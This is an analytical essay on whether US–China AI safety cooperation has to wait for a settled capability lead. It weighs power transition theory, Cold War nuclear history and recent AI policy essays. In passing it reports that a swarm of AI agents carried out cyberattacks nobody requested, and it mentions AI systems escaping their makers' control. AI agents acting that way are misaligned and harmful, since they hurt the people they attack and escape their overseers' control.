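# Must safety cooperation between rival AI powers wait for a settled capability lead?

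## The two views and how to test them

Safety cooperation between rival powers is joint action to lower the danger of a technology that both are developing. It ranges from an emergency telephone line to a treaty that caps what either side may build. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons safety in some years and refused to in others, while each prepared to fight the other. The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), now face a similar choice.

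Part of that choice is when to seek safety agreements. Washington and Beijing can seek them now, while their companies are still competing and neither government is sure where it will stand in two years. Or one of them can try to pull clearly ahead and bargain afterwards. The *lead-first view* is that serious safety cooperation comes only after a lead is settled, or that governments should seek it only then. The *mid-contest view* is that rivals can and do cooperate on safety before a lead is settled.

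Both views combine a description of how rivals behave with advice on how they should behave, and a reader can accept the description without the advice. Someone who concludes from Cold War history that rivals cooperate only once their ranking is settled might still advise trying earlier with AI, because the technology may not leave time to wait. Someone else might find that rivals made many deals in mid-race but think those deals were bad. The historical record is direct evidence about the description, but assessing the advice also requires a judgment about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is moving.

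### Two arguments

The lead-first argument goes as follows.

1. A state that is clearly ahead can slow down, or give away a safeguard, and still keep its place. Restraint costs it little.
2. A state that is clearly behind, and expects to stay there, has no hope of winning by racing. It does better by accepting rules in return for safety and a share of the benefits.
3. In an open race, a state that slows may lose first place, and it cannot count on its rival to slow as well. So both press on.
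4. Serious cooperation therefore has to wait for a settled lead, and a government that wants cooperation should secure the lead first.

The mid-contest argument starts from the danger.

1. A shared danger does not wait for a ranking. An accident, or a system that escapes its makers' control, can hurt both sides while they are still level.
2. A state that does not know whether it will win has reason to want insurance, in the form of rules that would protect it if it lost.
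3. A settled leader has less reason to bargain, because it can get most of what it wants without conceding anything.
4. Rivals can therefore reach agreements while the race is open, and waiting may throw away the best chance.

The two sides disagree about how a leading state would behave. Lead-first supporters argue that a leader can make concessions safely, and their opponents answer that it has no need to make any. They may both be right about the same government, since being able to make concessions safely doesn't give it a reason to make them. The answer therefore depends largely on what states with a secure lead have done.

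To illustrate the insurance premise, suppose a rule benefits a state that ends up behind by 10 and sets back a state that ends up ahead by 5. A state that puts its chance of finishing behind at *p* expects to gain by signing if 10*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. If both states think the race is even, *p* is one half for each, and both sign. If both agree that one state is the nine-to-one favourite, *p* is 0.1 for that state, and it refuses. The decision depends on each government's own estimate of its chances. If each privately gives itself an 80 per cent chance of winning, both refuse, even if the race looks open to outsiders.

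The calculation also treats the odds as fixed, and the lead-first side reasonably replies that some agreements change them. A limit that delays a state's development by three months matters little if the state is two years ahead, but may lose it the race if it is two months ahead. Restraint is therefore riskiest when the lead is small, which is also when states most want insurance. This reply applies to limits on capability but hardly at all to an emergency telephone line, which doesn't change who is ahead.

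Slowing down also doesn't always shrink a leader's lead by the full time lost. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies learn partly from American models, by distilling them (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and potentially by stealing them. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow somewhat too.

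The second lead-first premise, that the laggard will resign itself to its position, is probably the weakest. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. On their account, the laggard has to be pressured to negotiate even when the leader is well ahead.

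The advice in the lead-first view, unlike the description, also assumes that a state can move from an open race to a settled lead without setting off the disaster it hopes to avoid. Bauschard (2026) doubts this in *The Race to What?*, citing a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American AI effort, if they thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. Beijing could see a large American lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out.

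### Who holds each view

The best-known lead-first proposal for AI came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called for an "entente strategy". Ye (2024), in *On War*, a student paper on Clausewitz and AI, quotes its main terms: a US-led coalition "seeks to gain a clear advantage on powerful AI" and so to "achieve robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer a share of AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries, until its adversaries did better by giving up the competition than by continuing it. Amodei allowed that the advantage might be temporary, and he was writing more about the security of democracies than about accidents or loss of control. His proposal concerns bargaining with rivals in general, but a position on safety cooperation follows from it. Ye puts the reasoning more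 bluntly, writing that peace looks most achievable when one state has a decisive technological advantage, because that state can make its dominance plain and enforce what it negotiates.

In January 2026 Amodei was still close to this position. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical reading of Amodei's essay from that month, interprets the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.

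By September the position had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps need not come strictly in order, so talks with Beijing no longer had to wait for a victory.

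The lead remained part of the plan. According to Bauschard, the September essay held that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, and in a footnote he applauded the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responded to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

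So both the order and the use of the lead changed between 2024 and 2026. The entente strategy treated the lead as leverage for a later settlement, while the pacing essays treat it mainly as a safety margin, months that American companies can use to be cautious. The essays combine the first lead-first premise, applied to restraint at home, with mid-contest advice on diplomacy.

A rival may not accept the combination. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted that cooperation with China would eventually be necessary while asking for restrictions to slow China and widen the American lead.

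Other Americans hold similarly mixed views. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, recommends extending the US lead to gain time and bargaining power, while keeping international cooperation available as an option. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, Anthropic and many "tech hawks" reason that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something also slows China.

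Many American officials and advisers want a lead without any bargain to follow, so not all of them belong on the lead-first side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named a Chinese lead as the main danger (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that America must win the AI race, but neither remark is a theory of when to cooperate.

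The most careful statement on the side of cooperating mid-contest is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They list several reasons why rivals have worked together on strategic technology. Some risks are beyond any one state's power to manage. A leading state may share a safeguard because a rival's accident would hurt it too. Rivals may also want to reduce uncertainty about each other's intentions, or to split costs that neither can bear alone, as with the International Space Station. None of these reasons requires a settled lead, but Bucknall and colleagues make no claim about timing itself. In their analysis, the risk of cooperating depends on the area of work, and a state's position in the race is one of several complications.

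The physicist Max Tegmark argued that the entente strategy is flawed and contrary to US national security because nobody knows how to control the AI systems in question, so whoever builds them first loses along with everyone else. Lifland and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project had earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but they now think it may be better to start at home and widen the effort later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first reaches human-level AI wins outright, a belief that makes an early agreement look like surrender.

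China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this response to current geopolitics and suggests it may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If this is right, Beijing's willingness to talk depends more on whether Chinese companies find such signs than on which country is ahead.

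### Lead, parity and open contest

Testing the two views requires a way to tell when a ranking has settled. The *capability gap* is how far one rival is ahead in the technology at issue, measured in stock (warheads, or the computing power that trains and runs AI) or in time (months). A ranking is settled when both sides recognise it and expect it to last. It is a *settled lead* if one side is ahead and *settled parity* if the two are roughly equal. An *open contest* is a period in which at least one side expects the ranking to change soon.

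These definitions depend on expectations as much as on the size of the lead. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, but Soviet leaders meant to close the gap and were working on it. In AI, too, even a large lead in computing power is not obviously settled if its holder is anxious to defend it. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give the United States 3 to 17 times the computing power available to Chinese firms, depending on American enforcement and Chinese chip production. Yet *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was warning that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap in models.

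It is also unclear whether a lead in AI can settle. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over fully self-improving AI, models that build their successors without human help. One camp expects that the first country to develop it will gain a decisive lead. The other, which includes Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees it as one more step in ordinary progress. If the second camp is right, waiting for a settled lead may mean waiting indefinitely.

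Parity needs its own category because a settled lead combines stability and hierarchy, and either might explain cooperation. If historians found that rivals cooperate well under settled leads and badly in open contests, that would fit the lead-first view. It would fit equally well the idea that rivals cooperate once they stop expecting the ranking to change, regardless of who leads or whether anyone does. Only cases of settled parity can separate these explanations. If rivals cooperate as much at settled parity as under a settled lead, then stability matters and hierarchy does not, and a government gains nothing for safety by insisting on first place. If they cooperate under a settled lead but not at settled parity, hierarchy matters. Power transition theory, which links peace to the clear superiority of one state, gives reason to expect the second result.

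### Relative gains, dual use and verification

The first of three difficulties that come up in nearly every negotiation of this kind is *relative gains*. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula: U = V − k(W − V), where U is what the deal is worth to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference. If a state stands to gain 3 and its rival 5, the deal is worth 1 to it when k is 1, and −1 when k is 2. Grieco expected k to be larger between old adversaries, on matters of security, and for a state whose relative power is falling. The last condition matters for timing because a leader that sees its lead shrinking should be especially hard to bargain with. In AI, Bucknall and colleagues describe the leader's fear that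 joint safety work will help its rival narrow the gap in capabilities.

A *dual-use* technology has both peaceful and military uses, so help with one may also be help with the other. AI safety research raises this problem because a technique that makes a system safer may also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it. Other safety work could reveal secrets, since testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon requires knowledge of such weapons that no government wants to share. By contrast, the early electronic locks for nuclear weapons were simple enough that American experts could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked.

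*Verification* is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. It requires access, which can expose sensitive information. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, limits this exposure by using agreed sensor resolutions and allowing the host to inspect the aircraft before the flight, or even supply it. AI has nothing comparable yet. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification nascent and say there is no clear picture of what is technically possible.

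### Four steps of cooperation

In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (May 2026), a columnist for the American site Townhall describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. The weaker party, then, may remember cooperation as part of its defeat. The columnist's timeline is debatable, because it depends on which kind of cooperation is meant. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the crisis, but did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972.

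A scale with four steps keeps the kinds apart. It rises with what a state puts at risk.

- **Crisis communication** covers hotlines, notifications and incident reports. It costs neither side any capability.
- **Sharing safeguards** means passing on a device or method that prevents accidents or unauthorised use. The giver parts with knowledge.
- **Joint research or verification trials** bring experts from both sides to work on the same problem, often at sensitive sites. The Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out ways of monitoring nuclear tests, is the standard example.
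- **Limits on capability** stop a state from building, testing or deploying something it otherwise would.

Declarations about use are hard to place on the scale. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This restricts a practice, but neither side gave up anything it was known to be building and neither can check whether the other complies, so it belongs near the bottom. The two views are about governments, so they do not cover work between universities or companies. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, often for reasons unconnected with geopolitics.

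| Step | Expected on the lead-first view | Expected on the mid-contest view | Evidence against lead-first | Evidence against mid-contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communication | Possible at any time, but of little weight | Common in open contests, especially after a scare | Weak evidence at most, since supporters can concede this step | Rivals in open contests refuse even this after a scare |
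| Sharing safeguards | A leader shares once its lead is secure | A leader shares when it fears an accident, whatever the ranking | A leader shares while it expects its rival to catch up | A leader sees the danger but holds back until its lead is safe |
| Joint research or trials | Begins after the ranking settles | Begins during the contest and prepares the way for limits | Rivals open sensitive sites to each other in mid-race | Proposals fail in open contests over who would learn more, then succeed once the ranking settles |
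| Limits on capability | Only under a settled lead | Possible in open contests, at least where the limit would not decide the race | Rivals accept a binding limit with the ranking still open | Rivals that both fear the danger sign limits only after the ranking settles |

The top two steps matter most because they require a state to give up something that could affect its position relative to its rival. A lead-first supporter who counts only limits on capability as "serious" cooperation has an easier claim to defend, but that claim gives no reason to delay a hotline or a shared safeguard.

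In each case, the two governments' beliefs during negotiations matter more than what archives later revealed about their arsenals. Failed negotiations count as much as treaties, because looking only at successes would favor whichever view they happen to fit. An agreement that came late may have waited for a settled ranking, or for a seismometer good enough to detect violations, a new leader, or a frightening crisis. A treaty can also help to settle a contest, so the calm that followed one is not evidence of the conditions in which the two sides signed it.

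## What power transition theory says about conflict and cooperation

Power transition theory is the best-developed academic argument that one state's clear superiority keeps the peace. The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced it in his 1958 textbook *World Politics* to explain why great powers go to war. His followers later extended it to cooperation, by which they mostly meant economic and political union. Those who think safety cooperation must wait for a settled lead can draw on both parts, but Organski and his followers did not have safety agreements between rivals in mind.

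### Hierarchy, power and satisfaction

Organski began with a hierarchy of states, whereas most theories of international relations begin with anarchy, the absence of any government above the states. Rauch, in *Beyond Peace and War*, compares this hierarchy to a pyramid with the strongest state, the dominant power, at the top. The dominant power designed the international order to suit its own interests and convictions, and upholds it partly by force and partly through organisations in which it and its allies have extra votes. Kugler and Tamen, in *Regional Challenge*, add that the dominant power is the leader of a coalition of states that want similar rules, not a hegemon. The great powers rank below it, followed by the middle powers and then the small ones.

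In power transition theory, a state's power is its population multiplied by its output per person and by its political capacity, which is roughly how well its government can draw resources from its people. This measure does not include weapons. Population times output per person is gross domestic product (GDP), so researchers usually compare GDPs, sometimes adjusting them for political capacity.

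The formula favours large countries in the long run. Kugler and Tamen note that China has about four times as many people as the United States. Once Chinese output per person reaches a quarter of the American level, the two economies are the same size, and any further gain on the American level puts China ahead. Organski expected world leadership to pass to China eventually. Kugler and Tamen, writing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, estimated that China would overtake the United States in 30 to 50 years.

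In power transition theory, the risk of war depends on both a state's growing power and its satisfaction, or how far it accepts the existing rules and its share of the benefits. A satisfied state that catches up with the leader has no reason to overturn an order that serves it. A dissatisfied state does have a reason, but it won't attack until it has a chance of winning. Organski therefore expected major war when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant power and overtakes it. Under preponderance, when the dominant power is far ahead of everyone, the challenger cannot win and the dominant power has little to fight for, since it already has the order it wants.

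Balance-of-power theorists predict the opposite. In their view, equality keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning, and a large advantage tempts the stronger side to use it. Scholars have argued over this for decades, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off militarised disputes.

Popular versions of Organski's theory often leave out satisfaction. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that people now routinely compare China's rise with Germany's more than a century ago. Rauch objects to the common claim that rising powers always challenge the leader and usually end up fighting it. The theory allows for peaceful transitions, and some have occurred, including the American rise past Britain. Rauch also thinks the mistake leads to bad policy,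 because a government that treats every rising power as an enemy may create the dissatisfaction it fears.

### What 20 cases can show

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They took pairs of leading powers from 1860 onwards and sorted them by whether one state was far stronger, whether the two were about equal, and whether one was overtaking the other. This gave them 20 cases.

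| Relation between the two states | Cases | Major wars |
|---|---|---|
| One is preponderant | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking | 10 | 5 |

If five wars fell at random among 20 cases, all five would fall in the overtaking group only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the pattern is strong for such a small table. But this calculation assumes that the five wars are independent, and a test that counts pairs of states can count one world war several times. If the five were actually three separate wars, they would all fall in the overtaking group by chance about 11 per cent of the time. With two separate wars, the figure is 24 per cent.

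The evidence that preponderance brings peace is even weaker, since it rests on four cases. Even if the true risk of war under preponderance were one in four, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that all four cases were peaceful.

In the table, equal states avoided major war when neither was overtaking the other, just as preponderant states and their rivals did. There are only ten cases, but they suggest that overtaking was the danger and that a stable ranking was safe with or without a leader. This weakens the theory as an argument for waiting for a settled lead before cooperating, because the same table supports settled parity equally well.

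Lebow and Valentino (2009) object to more than the sample size. In *Lost in transition*, they found little support for any of the theory's main empirical implications. They argue that no state has been able to order the international system to its liking for long against the wishes of the other major powers, and that power transitions are remarkably rare. Kugler and Tamen's distinction between a dominant power and a hegemon partly answers this objection, since the theory doesn't require a leader who controls everything. But the less a dominant power can impose on the other major powers, the less reason there is to expect it to dictate a safety agreement to its chief rival.

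### Before the overtaking or after it

Organski and Kugler found that war came after the challenger had overtaken the dominant power. William Thompson, another political scientist, concluded that it came before, while the challenger was still catching up. The disagreement matters to a dominant power deciding when to negotiate. If Organski and Kugler are right, the dominant power is still fairly safe as its lead shrinks, until its rival catches up. If Thompson is right, the danger comes while the lead is shrinking, perhaps because the dominant power is tempted to strike while it can still win.

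DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, treated this as a sign of a deeper weakness. They judged the theory by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme progresses when its revisions lead to new, testable predictions and degenerates when they merely protect it from contrary evidence. Their overall verdict was favourable, and they counted the theory's extension to regional hierarchies, for example, as progress. But they found signs of degeneration in its treatment of when transition wars begin, who starts them and what causes them.

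The last of these is a problem for the lead-first view, which needs a mechanism as well as a correlation. A government that plans to secure a lead and then negotiate has to know why the lead would make its rival willing to negotiate. Bargaining models offer clearer mechanisms, including the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

*The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) gives the most detailed account of how behaviour should change as the gap closes, dividing a transition into five stages.

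| Stage | Balance of power | What Kugler and Zagare expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dominant state is preponderant | The challenger yields to its demands |
| 2 | The dominant state is ahead, but no longer by enough to dictate | The challenger resists demands but does not attack |
| 3 | The two are equal | Mutual deterrence or war; either side may attack |
| 4 | The challenger is slightly ahead | The challenger attacks and the old leader resists |
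| 5 | The challenger is preponderant | The old leader yields |

In the first stage, the stronger state can extract what it wants while losing little. Kugler and Zagare call this compellence. It resembles the end point of Amodei's 2024 entente strategy. But a challenger can yield without taking part in joint action. A hotline needs two willing operators, and a limit on capability usually binds both sides. The theory explains why a weak state would accept a rule, but not why a preponderant state would accept one for itself.

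The second stage also offers little motive for cooperation. Kugler and Zagare expect peace there because the dominant state is content with an order it controls and has little reason to demand changes. But a safety agreement is a change, so if the danger is new, as it was with nuclear weapons and is with AI, the contentment that prevents war could just as easily delay cooperation.

### The opposite prediction from nuclear deterrence

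Kugler and Zagare were arguing against what they call classical deterrence theory, which began with the strategist Bernard Brodie in 1946. Brodie reasoned that nuclear war would do more harm than any victory could justify, so a state certain of retaliation would not start one. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito later formalized this argument in a model where each state has two thresholds for the damage it expects to suffer. Above the higher one it will not start a war, below the lower one it might, and in between it is undecided. Once both states expect damage above their higher thresholds, each deters the other, and further weapons only add a margin of safety. Intriligator and Brito estimated that the superpowers reached this point around 1974.

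The two theories agree that war is unlikely when one state is preponderant, but they disagree about whether the danger comes before or after the two states become equal. In the classical theory, two equal states with large nuclear arsenals are as safe as they can be, but the transition to that condition is dangerous because for part of it only one side can deter the other. Kugler and Zagare expect the transition from preponderance to parity to be peaceful and the danger to start once the two states are equal.

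Kugler and Zagare's best evidence is that neither superpower attacked the other during the supposedly unstable years. A defender of classical deterrence theory can say that the United States was satisfied and so had no wish to attack. It is harder to explain why the Soviet Union did not strike China during their bitter quarrel, when China's nuclear forces were small. Kugler and Zagare conclude that the classical theorist can only attribute this to luck. They also concede that deterrence cannot be tested directly because there has been no nuclear war. When they wrote, their fourth stage, in which the challenger is slightly ahead, had never occurred in the nuclear age.

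Unlike power transition theory, the classical theory suggests a reason to expect safety agreements at parity. Two states that can destroy each other share an interest in preventing accidents and false alarms, whichever has the larger economy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles and missile defences in 1972, close to the date that Intriligator and Brito give for mutual deterrence.

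### Extending the theory to cooperation

Efird, Genna and Kugler (2003), in *From War to Integration*, widened the theory so that a single model covers both war and *integration*, the process by which states merge their markets and institutions. They report that tests on the past two centuries confirm the model. Kugler and Tamen set out its terms, which have the general form

CI = f(P, S, H).

- **CI** is the degree of conflict or integration, on one scale that runs from war to union. The conflict data come from a standard record of militarised disputes between states, and the cooperation data from scores that Genna devised to measure integration.
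- **P** is the challenger's power relative to the dominant state's, which the model measures by GDP.
- **S** is the joint satisfaction of the two states with the status quo between them.
- **H** describes the hierarchy around them. It is low when one power is clearly on top and high when several great powers are evenly matched.

The function *f* is non-linear. It includes a cubed term, and satisfaction interacts with power, so the effect of a narrowing gap depends on how satisfied the two states are. Kugler and Tamen explain that the cubed term moves the peak of conflict to just past parity, as supporters of the theory had argued for 40 years. Organski and Kugler's position in the timing dispute is therefore built into the shape of the curve.

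A much simpler formula, invented for illustration, shows how an interaction of this kind works. Let *r* be the challenger's power as a share of the dominant state's, and let *D* be the dissatisfaction of the pair, from −1 (both content) to 1 (both aggrieved). Hold the hierarchy fixed and define

X = *rD* − (1 − *r*)/2,

where a positive X means conflict and a negative X means cooperation. The term *rD* makes a grievance count for more as the challenger grows. The term (1 − *r*)/2 is the pressure that the dominant state can apply, which fades as the gap closes.

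In an aggrieved pair with *D* at 0.6, when the challenger has 40 per cent of the dominant state's power, X is 0.24 − 0.30, or −0.06, and the challenger grudgingly goes along. At 90 per cent, X is 0.54 − 0.05, or 0.49, and the two are in serious conflict. In a contented pair with *D* at −0.6, X is −0.54 at 40 per cent and −0.59 at 90 per cent, so relations hardly change as the gap closes.

Both results have counterparts in the real model. Kugler and Tamen write that a preponderant state may force even a dissatisfied challenger to cooperate. They also hold that satisfied states are much less likely to fight, and that integration is likely even after one satisfied state overtakes another. In the pure version of the theory, two satisfied states have no reason to fight, whatever their relative power.

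These claims lead to different policies. A government that believes in forced cooperation should build up its advantage, while one that believes in satisfaction should work on its rival's grievances, and the size of its advantage matters much less. The lead-first view rests on forced cooperation alone, so it can appeal to power transition theory only by leaving out satisfaction, which Rauch treats as the key to whether a transition is peaceful.

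Kugler and Tamen say that researchers can assess satisfaction from alliances, trade and military build-ups but cannot forecast it, and that there is little consensus on what makes it rise or fall. Using satisfaction to explain cooperation also risks circular reasoning. If signing a security agreement counts as a sign of satisfaction, then satisfaction cannot independently explain why states sign security agreements.

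Kugler and Tamen cite evidence that states with security agreements seldom fight each other, while states with only trade agreements fight as often as those with no agreements. This would be encouraging if it were not subject to the same difficulty. Security agreements may prevent wars, or perhaps only states with little to fight about sign them.

### From integration to safety agreements

Integration is a demanding kind of cooperation and a strange model for a deal between enemies. The leading example is Western Europe after 1945. Kugler and Tamen argue that the preponderance of the American-led NATO alliance kept the changing balance among Britain, France and Germany from leading to another war and prepared the way for the European Union. These countries were allies that accepted American leadership. Genna, in *Power Preponderance, Institutional Homogeneity, and the Likelihood of Regional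 Integration*, argues that preponderance and heavy trade together encourage integration, and that heavy trade makes countries' domestic institutions more alike. By contrast, the emergency line between Washington and Moscow required neither heavy trade nor similar institutions.

Preponderance is not the only factor, even in the study of integration. *Power Transition Theory and the Determinants of Regional Integration Agreement Accession* proposes that states join regional integration agreements when preponderance and satisfaction are both high and leave when both are low. The analysis found only weak support for the prediction about leaving.

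Applying this literature to safety agreements is therefore an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. Narrow agreements may be easier than integration, because they require less trust and leave each side's institutions alone. If so, rivals could reach them without the preponderance that deep integration needs. Limits on capability may instead be harder, because they directly affect the military balance, whereas a customs union mostly does not. Efird and colleagues leave room for both possibilities, concluding that structure sets the preconditions for conflict and cooperation but decision makers keep some leeway over which they get.

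### The Cold War by two measures

The Cold War is almost useless for checking the inference, because by the theory's own measure the United States was preponderant throughout. Researchers in this tradition usually count a challenger as having reached parity when it has at least 80 per cent of the dominant state's power. The Soviet economy was about 41 per cent as large as the American one in 1960 and about 40 per cent in 1980, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

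American preponderance cannot explain why the superpowers signed treaties in some years and refused in others, because on this account it stayed roughly the same for four decades. Someone who thinks safety cooperation must wait for a settled lead might welcome the account because it places every superpower safety agreement under American preponderance, but every failed negotiation took place under it as well.

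The capability gap did change when measured by nuclear forces. The United States had a monopoly in 1946, a large advantage through the 1950s and rough equality with the Soviet Union by the 1970s. We can therefore ask whether cooperation changed as the gap narrowed. Kugler and Zagare, writing about nuclear weapons, also treated the superpowers' relationship as a path from preponderance to parity.

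The American economic lead was also not settled, because Soviet leaders did not always expect it to last. In 1961 the Communist Party adopted a programme promising that Soviet output per person would pass the American level within the decade. The promise proved badly wrong, but a government that believes it will soon overtake its rival has little reason to bargain as if it will always be behind. For the Cold War cases, the nuclear balance and each government's expectations about it are therefore better guides than GDP to whether a lead was settled.

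### What the theory advises a leading state to do

Kugler and Tammen think the main goal of American policy should be "the creation of a satisfied China", and they do not advise the United States to extend its lead first and negotiate later. They say a dominant state and its challenger cannot directly control the growth of population and output that shifts power between them, but can change the status quo and so how satisfied each is. They favour a settlement over Taiwan and, in the long run, Chinese membership of NATO or something like it. They expected American preponderance in Asia to last about 25 years, which they thought was a short time for so large a task.

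By Kugler and Tamen's reasoning, a state that is ahead but expects its lead to shrink should start negotiating at once, while it is strong, because every year of delay weakens its position. This fits the lead-first belief that preponderance helps, but contradicts the advice to wait until the lead is larger or more secure.

Trying to enlarge the lead can also backfire. In power transition theory, export controls that slow China's AI companies may widen the gap in power but also breed the dissatisfaction Rauch warns about, and the net effect on cooperation could be negative. China's commerce ministry may have had tactical reasons for complaining about Amodei's pacing proposal, but under the theory, this kind of complaint is dangerous when it comes from a rising power.

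Standard power transition theory assumes that the dominant state is satisfied by definition, since it made the rules. Rauch disputes this too, because a leader's interests can change or the order it built can develop in ways it dislikes. He thinks the United States has defied the rules of its own order many times. Even Kugler and Tamen, who accept the standard theory, complain that the George W. Bush administration opposed the ban on nuclear tests and the restrictions on missile defence. The Soviet Union had collapsed a decade earlier, and the American lead was about as settled as a lead can be. The United States used that freedom in 2002 to leave the treaty on missile defences it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. One case proves little, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that a secure leader will want to restrain itself.

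### AI as a source of national power

The theory measures whole countries, while the argument about AI usually concerns models and chips. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted in August, tries to connect them. It argues that scholars too often treat AI as a single capability or sector. Organski's theory already traces power to population, the economy and political capacity, so a general-purpose technology that affects all three fits within it. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate how large the effects might be.

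Suppose a challenger's economy is 80 per cent as large as the dominant state's, the threshold for parity. If AI made the dominant state's economy grow three percentage points a year faster than the challenger's, the ratio would fall to about 60 per cent in ten years. A lasting advantage in AI could therefore restore preponderance, but only if it raised output, and only over a period that is very long by the AI industry's standards. If AI systems come to do much of the work that people do now, population will also matter less, and having four times as many people as the United States will no longer make China so likely to overtake it.

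Even where China and the United States stand today is in dispute. China's economy is already larger than the American one when economists adjust for differences in prices, but smaller at market exchange rates, so a supporter of the theory could place the two countries either before or after the overtaking.

A lead in AI models could matter long before it shows up in GDP. Kugler and Zagare argued that even a marginal advantage from a technological breakthrough can upset deterrence. They noted that every American president since Kennedy had worried about a "missile gap" or a "window of vulnerability", and that Mikhail Gorbachev strongly opposed Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. If governments come to see AI in the same way, a lead of a few months could alarm the trailing state without giving the leader anything like the preponderance Organski had in mind.

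## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a monopoly and no agreement

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. If a commanding lead helps rivals agree on safety, that should have been a good year to reach an agreement, and the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted one. The United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945. The Soviet Union joined the call in December, and in January 1946 the United Nations created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to work out the details. The commission stopped work in November 1949 without an agreement.

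### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. A board of five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, advised the committee. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The best-known consultant was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

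*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check. Most of the steps that lead to a bomb also lead to peaceful atomic power, so inspectors at a legal plant would have to guess its owner's intentions. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Worst of all, as long as nations ran such plants themselves, each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

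The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run the plants that turned it into bomb material, while countries kept safer activities such as research with radioactive tracers. This was possible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The arrangement would also make inspection much easier, because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, and any other such plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a warning and the means to respond.

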